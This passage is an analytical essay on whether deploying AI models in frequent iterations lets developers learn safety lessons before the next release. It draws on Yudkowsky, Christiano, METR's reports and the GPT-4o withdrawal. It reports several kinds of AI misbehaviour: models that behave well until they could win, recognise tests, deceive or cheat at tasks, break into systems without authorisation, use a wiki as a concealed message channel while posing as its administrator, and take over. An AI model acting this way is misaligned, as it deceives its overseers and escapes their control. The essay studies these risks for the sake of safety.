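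Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if its aims are wrong. He allowed for many earlier tries with weaker systems, but argued that developers can only train and test an AI where its failure is survivable, and must then hope that the result holds where failure isn't survivable. Some problems may not appear until an AI is that capable. For example, an AI can't face a real choice about whether to overpower its makers until it is able to do so.

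In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to resist correction, and "after", when it could kill everyone if it tried. They argue that engineers must finish their work before the AI crosses this gap, even though the only test that counts comes afterwards. They compare the task to building a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach to repair after launch.

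The explainer *What is the "sharp left turn"?* breaks the scenario down into separate claims. With Yudkowsky's point added, the argument against relying on earlier models runs roughly as follows:

1. At some point an AI's abilities will quickly extend to many areas beyond its training.
2. Alignment methods that worked before will fail during this change.
3. By then the AI will be too powerful for people to correct it.

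The conclusion depends mainly on the second premise. If that premise is false, the AI still behaves well after a jump in ability, and nobody needs to correct it. The third premise is hard to dispute if the AI is powerful enough, and some of Yudkowsky's critics accept it.

The first premise matters less than people often assume. A fast jump would leave fewer intermediate models to learn from, making the old methods more likely to fail. But an AI that improved slowly could also behave well while it expected to lose and stop once it expected to win. Mowshowitz similarly thinks that with enough capability many current trends in AI behaviour would reverse, perhaps suddenly or gradually. OpenAI's contrast between a continuous and a discontinuous world therefore only partly answers the objection, because it addresses how fast abilities grow and not whether good behaviour lasts as they grow.

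The evolutionary analogy supports the second premise only weakly, because developers can repeatedly inspect an AI's aims and retrain it if they are wrong, and nothing like this happened to humans under natural selection. Some people hold the opposite view, that alignment carries over farther than capabilities do, partly because recognising good conduct is easier than performing a difficult task well. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* sets out both positions and traces the disagreement partly to different assumptions about supervision. An AI's aims are less likely to drift if people keep checking and correcting it as it learns, while an AI that learns by itself for long periods is in a situation more like that of early humans. The review's conclusion is mostly pessimistic, and the trend towards agents that work alone for days gives some support to that pessimism.

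### Christiano's case for learning along the way

Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and pioneered training AI on people's judgements of its output, has given the most developed reply. His *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already has enormous effects, because so many people are trying to make AI useful. He thought the comparison with apes was misleading because evolution had not been selecting apes for the ability to develop technology. Developers do select AI systems for usefulness, so they should see steadier gains.

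He called this a slow takeoff, but the name can mislead. By his definition, the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At recent growth rates, a doubling takes more than twenty years.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepted that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejected the claim that they can learn nothing useful from earlier experiments and failures. Weaker systems will probably also deceive people and cheat at tasks, but often clumsily enough for someone to notice. Researchers can also produce small versions of a failure on purpose and use them to compare remedies.

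A simple calculation illustrates how far apart the two sides are. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model would turn against it given a good opportunity, and then observes the model behaving well. If every such model would wait for its chance, the good behaviour is no evidence and the probability stays at 10%. If half of such models would have given themselves away by now, the probability falls to about 5%, and if nine in ten would have, it falls to about 1%. The value of experience with weak models therefore depends heavily on how often a badly aligned one slips up where people can see it. Models' ability to recognise tests lowers that rate, while good monitoring raises it.

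The second part of the reply is that each generation of AI can help align the next. A trusted model could check a stronger model's work, search for faults in it and do much of the research on how to train it. Each model would only need to supervise one slightly stronger than itself, which is far easier than supervising a superintelligence directly. The approach also depends on people catching mistakes along the way. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing on good alignment, and nobody noticed the failures, the chance of ten successes in a row would be about 60%.

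### Where Christiano stood in November 2026

Christiano can be cited in support of iterative deployment, but he has become very worried about an AI takeover. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2026, and in November he gave that year's Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as opening with a warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the American military.

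Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). He put the risk over three years near 50% if AI companies took no active steps to prevent it, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026). Both figures are one person's judgements rather than measurements.

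Christiano's view of the technical methods bears more directly on the second premise. In an interview summarised in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said that better grading, and stopping models from cheating it, would help for the next few generations of models. But he did not think any single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope was that AI systems would work out a solution while rapidly improving one another. On the current path, he gave a one-in-three chance that within a year there could be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government. He wanted companies to stop improving their algorithms until they could protect their models and research from theft.

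This is consistent with what he argued in 2018 and 2022, since he never claimed that a continuous takeoff would be safe. But it makes the optimistic reply too weak to support OpenAI's argument. If today's methods will work for a few more generations but perhaps not after that, the second premise is true for now and may become false when it matters most. Handing the problem to AI systems also means trusting models whose alignment depends on the earlier lessons having held.

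### What has carried over so far

So far, safety lessons have survived jumps in capability better than the objection might suggest. Christiano and colleagues introduced their method of learning from human preferences in 2017, on video games and simulated robots. People compared pairs of short clips, and the system learned to do more of what they preferred. In 2022 OpenAI applied the same basic method to GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI later used the method for ChatGPT and GPT-4, and reported that GPT-4 answered requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

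So one method kept working when it moved from simulated robots to chatbots, and then through several large increases in ability. It also kept its main weakness, which is that it trains a model to produce what people approve of, including flattery. OpenAI's remedies for sycophancy seem to have carried over to GPT-5 too.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that a weaker model can teach a stronger one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had a model about as capable as GPT-2 label the answers to a range of language tasks, then trained GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. GPT-4 did much better than its teacher. When the researchers adjusted the training to let GPT-4 favor its own confident answers over the labels, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5. The results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer,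 the task most like real alignment training. The experiment also provides little evidence about a student that is trying to mislead its teacher, since GPT-4 had no reason to do so.

The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence for each side. After discovering its test models' break-ins, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity, mostly from tests and training, and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that might have involved the internet. It found no other cases as serious as the four it already knew about. That fits Christiano's picture, in which models fail in limited ways that people can investigate and correct before a catastrophe. But one of the four dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search missed it, and the company found it only in August, while gathering records to share with METR. Because nobody noticed it for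 seven months, it was much less useful as a warning than Christiano's argument requires.

All of this evidence comes from models that could not have taken over. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect alignment methods to appear to work on such models, so the successes are weaker evidence against their view than against one that predicted early failure.

### What would favour each side

The two sides disagree about things that would happen before a takeover, so researchers can gather better evidence without waiting for one. A useful experiment would be to settle on an alignment method using one model, publish a forecast of how it will perform on a much more capable successor, and then apply it unchanged. Christiano's side would have a stronger case if such forecasts kept coming true for abilities that the earlier model lacked. Its case would be stronger still if researchers deliberately gave some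 models bad aims and other teams, who weren't told which ones, kept identifying those models as the models became more capable.

The objection would be stronger if a serious fault appeared in a capable model and a search of its predecessors' records found no milder version. It would also be stronger if a method worked on several generations in a row and then failed on the next, even though developers applied it the same way.

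Comparing how models behave in obvious and disguised tests would be especially informative. If a model behaves equally well in both, even when researchers suppress whatever inside it represents the suspicion of being tested, its good scores probably reflect how it behaves in general. If scores on obvious tests improve with each generation while scores on disguised ones don't, developers are mostly teaching their models to recognise tests.

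## Whether lessons arrive before the next model

OpenAI's third premise is that developers learn what they need from one model, and act on it, before they release the next. The natural way to test this is with Collingridge's response time, which for an AI model covers five steps: the harm appears, someone notices it, someone explains it, the developer finds a fix, and the developer uses that fix in training the next model.

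Suppose a developer releases a model at the start of January, and a fault in it takes six months to go through all five stages. If the developer releases a new model every two months, the lesson comes too late for the models released at the start of March, May and July, and September's is the first to benefit. If the developer releases one model a year, the lesson arrives six months before the next model. The number of models released too early to benefit from a lesson is roughly the response time divided by the interval between releases.

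The time the last stage takes varies a lot. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt in one night in April 2025. Further training takes longer, and a developer may not be able to fix a fault from the first phase of training until it next trains a model from scratch. Lessons can also be delayed because nobody acts on them, as happened with the suggestion that ChatGPT prompt heavy users to take breaks.

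### Release intervals and real delays

*The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) claims that by the time anyone formally identifies a failure, developers have moved on by several generations. Recent release dates make this plausible. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), and Anthropic announced its next major model, Mythos Preview, about two months later (*Over eight months of progress in two*). Google released four Gemini 4 models in just over five weeks (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). By comparison, almost three years passed between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

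| Developer | Some major releases and announcements |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Mythos Preview (April), Fable 5 (June), Opus 5 (July), Opus 5.5 (September), Fable 5.2 (November) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-5.2 (December), GPT-5.4 (March 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol (July), GPT-6 Astra (September), GPT-6.2 Astra (November) |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon (13 October to 18 November 2026) |

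The four Gemini 4 models in the table differ in how they trade speed against depth, so they may be closer to versions of one model than to successive generations. If so, a lesson about one might apply to all four, but they might also share an undiscovered fault.

The time that companies and outsiders have taken to learn from documented problems ranges from days to months.

| Problem | Began or first appeared | Later step | Delay | Some models that came out in between |
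|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery | Rollout on 24 April 2025 | OpenAI finished restoring the old version on about 29 April | 5 days | None |
| Emotional reliance among heavy users | OpenAI's study, March 2025 | OpenAI made it a standard test, October 2025 | 7 months | GPT-5 |
| Unauthorised access by an early version of Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Anthropic discovered it, August 2026 | 7 months | Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Opus 5 |
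| OpenAI agents' misuse of a German wiki | May 2026 | The public learned of it, September 2026 | Over 3 months | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Anthropic's models possibly crossing a warning threshold | Models of 15 July 2026 | METR published its review, 5 November | 16 weeks | Opus 5.5 |

The flattery was dealt with most quickly because users could see it. The emotional reliance built up slowly, and the January case went unnoticed in Anthropic's records.

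The wiki case involved a different kind of delay. OpenAI's agents had used an old German-language wiki as a message board while working together on tasks, and one of them had posed as the wiki's administrator. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seems to have known about this months before anyone else. If so, the company could have applied the lesson to its next model before other developers and regulators had a chance to learn from it.

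Five cases can't establish a typical delay. Developers probably fix many small faults within days and never write about them, which would make the usual response faster than those in the table. But the faults with the longest delays are also missing, because nobody has found them yet.

Outside researchers also have trouble keeping up. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that a METR paper on when AI agents become more expensive than people didn't cover Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, because all three came out after the models it studied. Measurement is also getting harder, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. It put Opus 4.6's horizon at about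 12 hours, but the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because its tests contained few tasks that long. Evaluators therefore need to build harder tests before they can say much about the newest models, and building them takes time.

### How much faster AI research has become

Developers now use AI to help build its successors, which could further shorten the time for learning. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewing internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that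 AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

The figure is uncertain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the test scores, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR suggests that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' ability, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help rivals speed up, so readers have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust.

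If the estimate is about right, developers have less time to learn even if they release models no more often than before. Cotra reports that the time horizon for software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. If a model could manage five-hour tasks, its successor six months later could manage nearly ten-hour tasks at that pace, or nearly twenty-hour tasks at twice the pace. At the faster pace, a developer that needs six months to learn how to supervise the first model would apply the lesson to a model that works alone for almost four times as long.

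Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's report as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed it. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report.) Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

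The acceleration is also harder to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from a jump at Mythos. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes the acceleration much clearer. By the time the public starts using a model, its developer may already have a stronger one, so some of the time for applying lessons has passed before anyone outside can learn them.

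Google DeepMind has given mixed accounts of how much AI speeds up its work. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. According to Faisal's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026), the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to design, train and debug its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities in an interview published on 29 November. He also credited it for the faster launches, but did not claim that the process runs by itself.

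Both accounts could be true if AI mainly helps Google finish and release models more often, without yet raising the rate of improvement much. Each Google model would then improve less on the one before. More models would be released too early to use any given lesson, but these would differ less from the model the lesson came from. If Kavukcuoglu is right that AI also improved the models substantially, Google's position is closer to Anthropic's.

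OpenAI has mostly published figures on how much its researchers use AI. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. The median researcher spent more than $600 a day on computing for agents, and researchers each ran more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. These figures don't measure how much faster the models are improving, because an agent's workday may be worth much less than a person's. A person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

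AI should shorten response times too. OpenAI already has models search conversations for new faults and test unreleased models on old conversations. But some stages don't speed up with more computing power. If a harm takes three months of ordinary use to appear and three more to explain and fix, making the explanation and fix ten times as fast cuts the total from six months to about three and a third. When a harm develops slowly in people, as dependence on a chatbot does, the response can't take less time than the harm takes to appear. Faults that show up in computer records, such as a break-in, don't have this minimum delay, and for them AI could plausibly help the developer keep pace.

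OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats AI self-improvement as critical if, for several months, a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example four weeks. OpenAI thinks existing oversight might then be unable to identify and deal with new risks, and it would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. METR's estimate for Anthropic is well short of a fivefold speed-up. But at the current pace, lessons that take seven months to arrive, as with emotional reliance, already come too late for the next model, so this threshold seems too high for slow-moving harms.

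### Whether frequent release keeps the steps small

A company's decision to release a model may also affect the pace of progress, which the argument so far has treated as given. Supporters of frequent release argue that companies keep improving their models whether or not the public sees them. If a company withholds its work for a year, they say, the public gets a year's progress at once, which is a bigger shock than getting it in six smaller steps. OpenAI's 2023 case for a gradual transition relied on this idea, as did Brockman's suggestion of releasing checkpoints. Critics reply that releases attract money and rivals, which make everyone go faster. Mowshowitz made this point about ChatGPT in his reply to OpenAI's 2025 statement.

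Both could be right, because they are about different quantities. Suppose a developer releasing one model a year improves its technology by one unit a month, and releasing every two months brings in enough money and competition to double that rate.

| | One release a year | A release every two months |
|---|---|---|
| Progress per month | 1 unit | 2 units |
| Size of each step | 12 units | 4 units |
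| Progress during a six-month response time | 6 units | 12 units |

Frequent release doubles the pace of progress but makes each step a third of the size. The smaller steps help people who have to get used to each new model. But by the time people have learned a lesson from one model, the technology has moved twice as far beyond it, so those trying to learn from a model's mistakes would be better off with slower progress.

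Mythos Preview is a serious exception to the claim that frequent releases keep steps small. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that it could complete tasks of about 87 hours, compared with 12 hours for Opus 4.6 two months earlier. The estimate converts a score on a general index into a time horizon, and the 12-hour starting point is very uncertain, so the true increase could be much smaller. Still, the estimate suggests that releasing models two months apart doesn't guarantee a small step. Supporters could fairly answer that people would have faced an even bigger jump if Anthropic had never released Opus 4.6.

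There is better evidence that release brings in money than that it speeds up progress. ChatGPT may have gained users faster than any earlier product. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and notes that more revenue pays for more computing power. It is harder to say what would have happened without ChatGPT, because rivals were already building language models and had not waited when OpenAI withheld GPT-2.

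METR's findings also complicate the critics' case. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain Anthropic's recent acceleration, and it attributes most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. A company can get that help from a model it never releases. So although ChatGPT probably shortened the intervals between models by drawing in investment and competitors, withholding models now would do less to lengthen them. A company that stopped releasing models would lose income it needs for future computing power, but it could still use its models for research.

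Even companies that want to slow down have found it hard to do so alone. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve AI more slowly (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR was then partway through the study that found Anthropic speeding up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote the same month that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace. He also thought the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was the need to build defences.

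The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires for a kind of risk if another developer builds or releases a system with high-risk capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

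These conditions stop OpenAI from weakening its safeguards to the level of a careless rival's, but the rival's level still determines how far OpenAI can go. The test of overall risk may also be easy to pass, since once one dangerous system is available, a second may seem to add little risk. If several companies reasoned this way, each could relax its safeguards believing that it added little risk, while their combined effect was large. The clause covers the strength of safeguards, not release dates, but strong safeguards take time to build and test, so relaxing them would also make it easier to release a model before lessons from the last one had arrived.

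### Whether society has time to learn

A company can retrain a model within months. Schools, courts and legislatures usually take much longer to change, so society may be several models behind even when the company is not.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, use "adaptation" for measures that reduce the harm from an AI capability once it has spread, without changing the AI itself. Against AI-written emails that trick employees into revealing secrets, for example, a company could make staff contact details harder to find, train people to recognise the emails, and plant false documents so that whatever thieves steal is less useful. Adapting well means repeating a cycle of three steps:

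1. Identify and assess the risks, and forecast new ones.
2. Find possible responses and judge which are worthwhile.
3. Put them into practice and measure whether they work.

Release helps with the first step because it shows how people use a model and what goes wrong. It helps much less with the third, which needs money, capable institutions and agreement about what to do. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Harm is often harder to trace to AI than to cigarettes. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release to give society more time. They warn, however, that AI may still create problems faster than institutions can respond, and that some damage could become permanent if not stopped early.

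In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic about the time available. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and distinguish between inventing a method, developing products, and diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt those products. Narayanan's slides of the same title give language models as an example of an invention, code editors built on them as products, and individuals making simple apps as early adoption. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, diffusion lags decades behind the technology because institutions and regulators limit its speed. On this view, there is time to learn even when new models come out every two months, because a hospital, for example, may take years to adopt any of them.

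Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore doesn't depend on models improving slowly. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they found it strange that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people. A critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies.

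Slow diffusion protects people best where an institution, such as a hospital, stands between them and a model that could hurt them. Nobody had to approve ChatGPT before hundreds of millions of people began using it, and fraudsters don't wait for regulators either. AI companies have also adopted AI extremely quickly in their own research, the use most likely to shorten the time everyone else has to learn. Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right about hospitals, but they could still be wrong about how much time society has overall.

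Governments have to decide how long to wait for evidence. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, written by an international panel of experts under Yoshua Bengio, called this the "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act early on weak evidence, their measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective. If they wait for strong evidence, a rapid advance may leave society unprepared or even make protection impossible. Collingridge's dilemma has the same two sides, but in his cases a technology usually took years to become hard to control. With AI, a careful study of one model could arrive after several newer models have been released.

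Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that mature methods for managing AI risk could take decades to develop, so companies should adopt rough versions now and revise them often, as they do with products. He points to companies' commitments to add specific protections if a model shows specific dangerous abilities. (Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.) Frequent revision would shorten the response time for safety rules as well as for models. But companies would still be writing and revising their own rules, and governments can't easily copy the method because each change to a law means another political fight. Karnofsky suggests laws that require outside audits but leave the details open, and public institutes that start with limited powers. Either would give governments something to build on when evidence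 arrived, though they might still need new legislation to act on it.

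## Whether deployment makes AI harder to change

Even a timely lesson from deployment is useful only if someone can still act on it. OpenAI's fourth premise is that people can still change course after a model is released. Collingridge's power problem, by contrast, is that wide use makes a technology hard to change. Which is right for AI depends partly on what people want to change.

Someone who drafts letters with ChatGPT every day may depend on one version of the model, because they know its manner; on ChatGPT itself, where they keep their old conversations; or on having some AI to help with letters, whoever makes it. OpenAI may also become a company that other firms and governments find hard to do without. Any of these can become entrenched while the others remain easy to change. Replacing one version with another shows only that the version was replaceable. If the new version is better,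 replacing the old one may deepen people's dependence on the product, on AI in general and on the company.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a popular model, from ChatGPT, and its users made the company bring it back. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to Wu (2026) in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. When GPT-5 came out on 7 August, OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other old models, and existing conversations opened in GPT-5 instead. OpenAI gave no notice period, as Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. TechBriefly (2025) reported that OpenAI had wanted to simplify a confusing menu of models.

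Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how some of the people who complained had lost a way of working, while others felt they had lost a friend. Altman promised the next day to restore the model for subscribers, and by 12 August all paying ChatGPT users could choose it again. He called the sudden withdrawal a mistake and promised "plenty of notice" before any future one. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, admitted he was surprised by how attached people were.

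OpenAI had safety reasons to retire GPT-4o, which it had just restored. Doctors had linked the model to cases of psychotic delusion, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima. The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, said that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusion it had collected involved GPT-4o. The model was the default for well over a year, so it would probably account for most cases even if it were no worse than other models. In October Altman told users that GPT-4o was harming some of them, but promised to keep it for paying adults for the time being.

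OpenAI found a way to limit the harm without removing GPT-4o. In late September it began testing a system that could pass emotionally sensitive messages to GPT-5 or a reasoning model (Turley, quoted in Willison 2025). The system did this whichever model the user had picked, and many users loyal to GPT-4o resented it.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimated in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that this could mean about 100,000 people, while the Journal estimated that it could be several hundred thousand. The percentage also understates demand, because only subscribers could use GPT-4o, and they had to select it from a submenu for each new chat. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all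 users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

OpenAI had another reason besides the low usage. Its officials said in internal meetings that they had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain, people briefed on the decision told the Journal. By then a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and other harm involving ChatGPT users, and the plaintiffs' lawyers said the suits had pushed the company to act.

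Protesters collected more than 20,000 signatures on petitions, but this time OpenAI went ahead. Different groups lost access at different times.

| From | Who could use GPT-4o through OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | ChatGPT users, and software developers through the API |
| 7 August 2025 | Developers only, once GPT-5 had reached a user's ChatGPT account |
| 12 August 2025 | All paying ChatGPT users, and developers |
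| 13 February 2026 | Organisations that had built it into custom versions of ChatGPT, and developers |
| 3 April 2026 | Developers only |
| 14 January 2027 | Nobody, if OpenAI keeps to its schedule |

### Entrenchment or a badly handled change

OpenAI mostly attributed the August backlash to poor handling. It said afterwards that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to a new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit* reports that Turley told reporters a product of this size had to give people "some level of predictability", and that the company adopted a schedule for retiring models.

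*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) offers some support for this view. The study covers 1,482 English posts that 381 accounts made during the nine days around the first removal. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. Users' rights came up in 27.7% of the posts that complained of losing a choice, compared with 14.9% of the others. Among the 31 posts with the harshest language, such as "forced", the share was 52%. Expressions of grief showed no such pattern. A gentler withdrawal might therefore have provoked less anger about rights, but probably about as much grief.

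But more notice didn't end the protest. Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and found that activity peaked around the final retirement, which came with two weeks' warning. Two weeks is hardly "plenty of notice", but users had also had six months since the first removal to look for something else. Few seem to have done so. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives, while 28% of those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o said that nothing else was equivalent. Wu classified the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, so small differences between categories deserve little weight. The sample would also tend to miss people who had switched happily, because they had no reason to post under the protest's hashtag.

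The attachment was real, and poor handling made its effects worse, but it only weakly entrenched a single version. It delayed OpenAI by 190 days, and the posts tailed off after February. OpenAI then retired the GPT-5.1 models less than four weeks after GPT-4o, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Platformer had expected the backlash to make OpenAI change ChatGPT more slowly, as Google does with its widely used document editor.

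Those 190 days still mattered because people kept using a model throughout them that OpenAI's chief executive believed was hurting some users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern. This can happen even if the model has no wish to survive.

OpenAI said that feedback from the protest also directly influenced GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is. But GPT-4o's warmth seems to have contributed to its harm as well as its appeal. A developer can remove a version within weeks and still face pressure to restore the quality that made it risky. That pressure seems more worrying than loyalty to one version, because it carries over from each model to the next.

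The GPT-4o case also complicates Collingridge's hope that giving every affected group a veto would keep technology correctable, because vetoes that make it harder to introduce something harmful can also make it harder to withdraw. If GPT-4o's admirers had held a veto, they would have used it to keep the model available while other users' families were suing over it.

The episode gives no sign that people were ready to leave ChatGPT, let alone AI. Lai found few accounts of people switching to a rival service, partly because many users thought of their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model. ChatGPT already had about 700 million weekly users, and ITC.ua reported that traffic doubled despite the botched launch. OpenAI could remove GPT-4o fairly easily because it had another model to offer in its place, but anyone who wanted people to use less AI would have no such substitute.

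### Software, money, politics and skills

A model can become hard to change because software depends on it, as well as because people are attached to it. Software's dependence can be more rigid, because a program that sends requests to a retired model stops working until somebody updates it. OpenAI therefore gives developers longer warnings than it gave ChatGPT users. In July 2026 it announced that it would shut down a group of older audio models the following January, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. VentureBeat reported that developers using one version of GPT-4o had about three months to move. The main GPT-4o models stay in the API for eleven months after subscribers lost them, until 14 January 2027, as Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) confirms.

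Developers also ask for old models to be kept. One thread on the OpenAI Developer Community forum is a request for OpenAI to reconsider retiring two speech models because "familiar voices matter". OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes temporary access to older models for large organisations whose work relies on them. These arrangements keep withdrawals orderly, but six months is longer than the gap between many successive models, so an old model can remain in service after its maker has released several better ones.

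Switching to a new model takes work because a business learns by trial and error which instructions get good results from a particular model, and some of that knowledge is useless with another. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) calls this learning-based lock-in, though it notes that published tools and settings can reduce the work. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) draws on older economics to argue that such switching costs give a supplier power over its customers once they have committed. It also gives a reason to expect few suppliers, since very large models concentrate development in a handful of well-funded companies.

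*The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026), however, argues that dependence on a model supplier is easier to escape than dependence on ordinary business software. Several companies offer comparable models, and a firm that writes its own programs with AI keeps the code when it switches. None of these arguments measures how often customers switch. If switching is easy, no single AI company becomes indispensable, but businesses may feel safer building everything around AI and so could come to depend more on the technology itself.

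A successful model also brings in money that its developer comes to need. Wu cites estimates that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose by 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o and reached $20.3 million that month, a record at the time. People inside OpenAI credited the model with large increases in daily users. In a 2024 submission to the US government, OpenAI said again that selling access to its models helped pay for research, safety and policy work. A developer that withdraws a popular product therefore risks some of its safety budget as well as its profits. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Altman expects to spend trillions of dollars on data centres, which adds to the financial pressure. This is evidence of a motive to keep popular models, but it does not show that OpenAI kept any particular model for the money, and the company eventually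 withdrew GPT-4o from paying users.

The evidence on whether deployment builds political support for AI is harder to interpret. The new US administration revoked the previous president's order on AI safety, and its 2025 action plan warned against "smothering" AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage" (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025, *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*). People who argue that it is too early to regulate can later argue that too many jobs and businesses depend on the technology, a pattern Collingridge would have recognised. But governments might favour AI for reasons such as rivalry with other countries, even if few of their citizens used it. Nobody has separated that support from any that deployment created. Wide use also creates opponents, such as the families who sued OpenAI.

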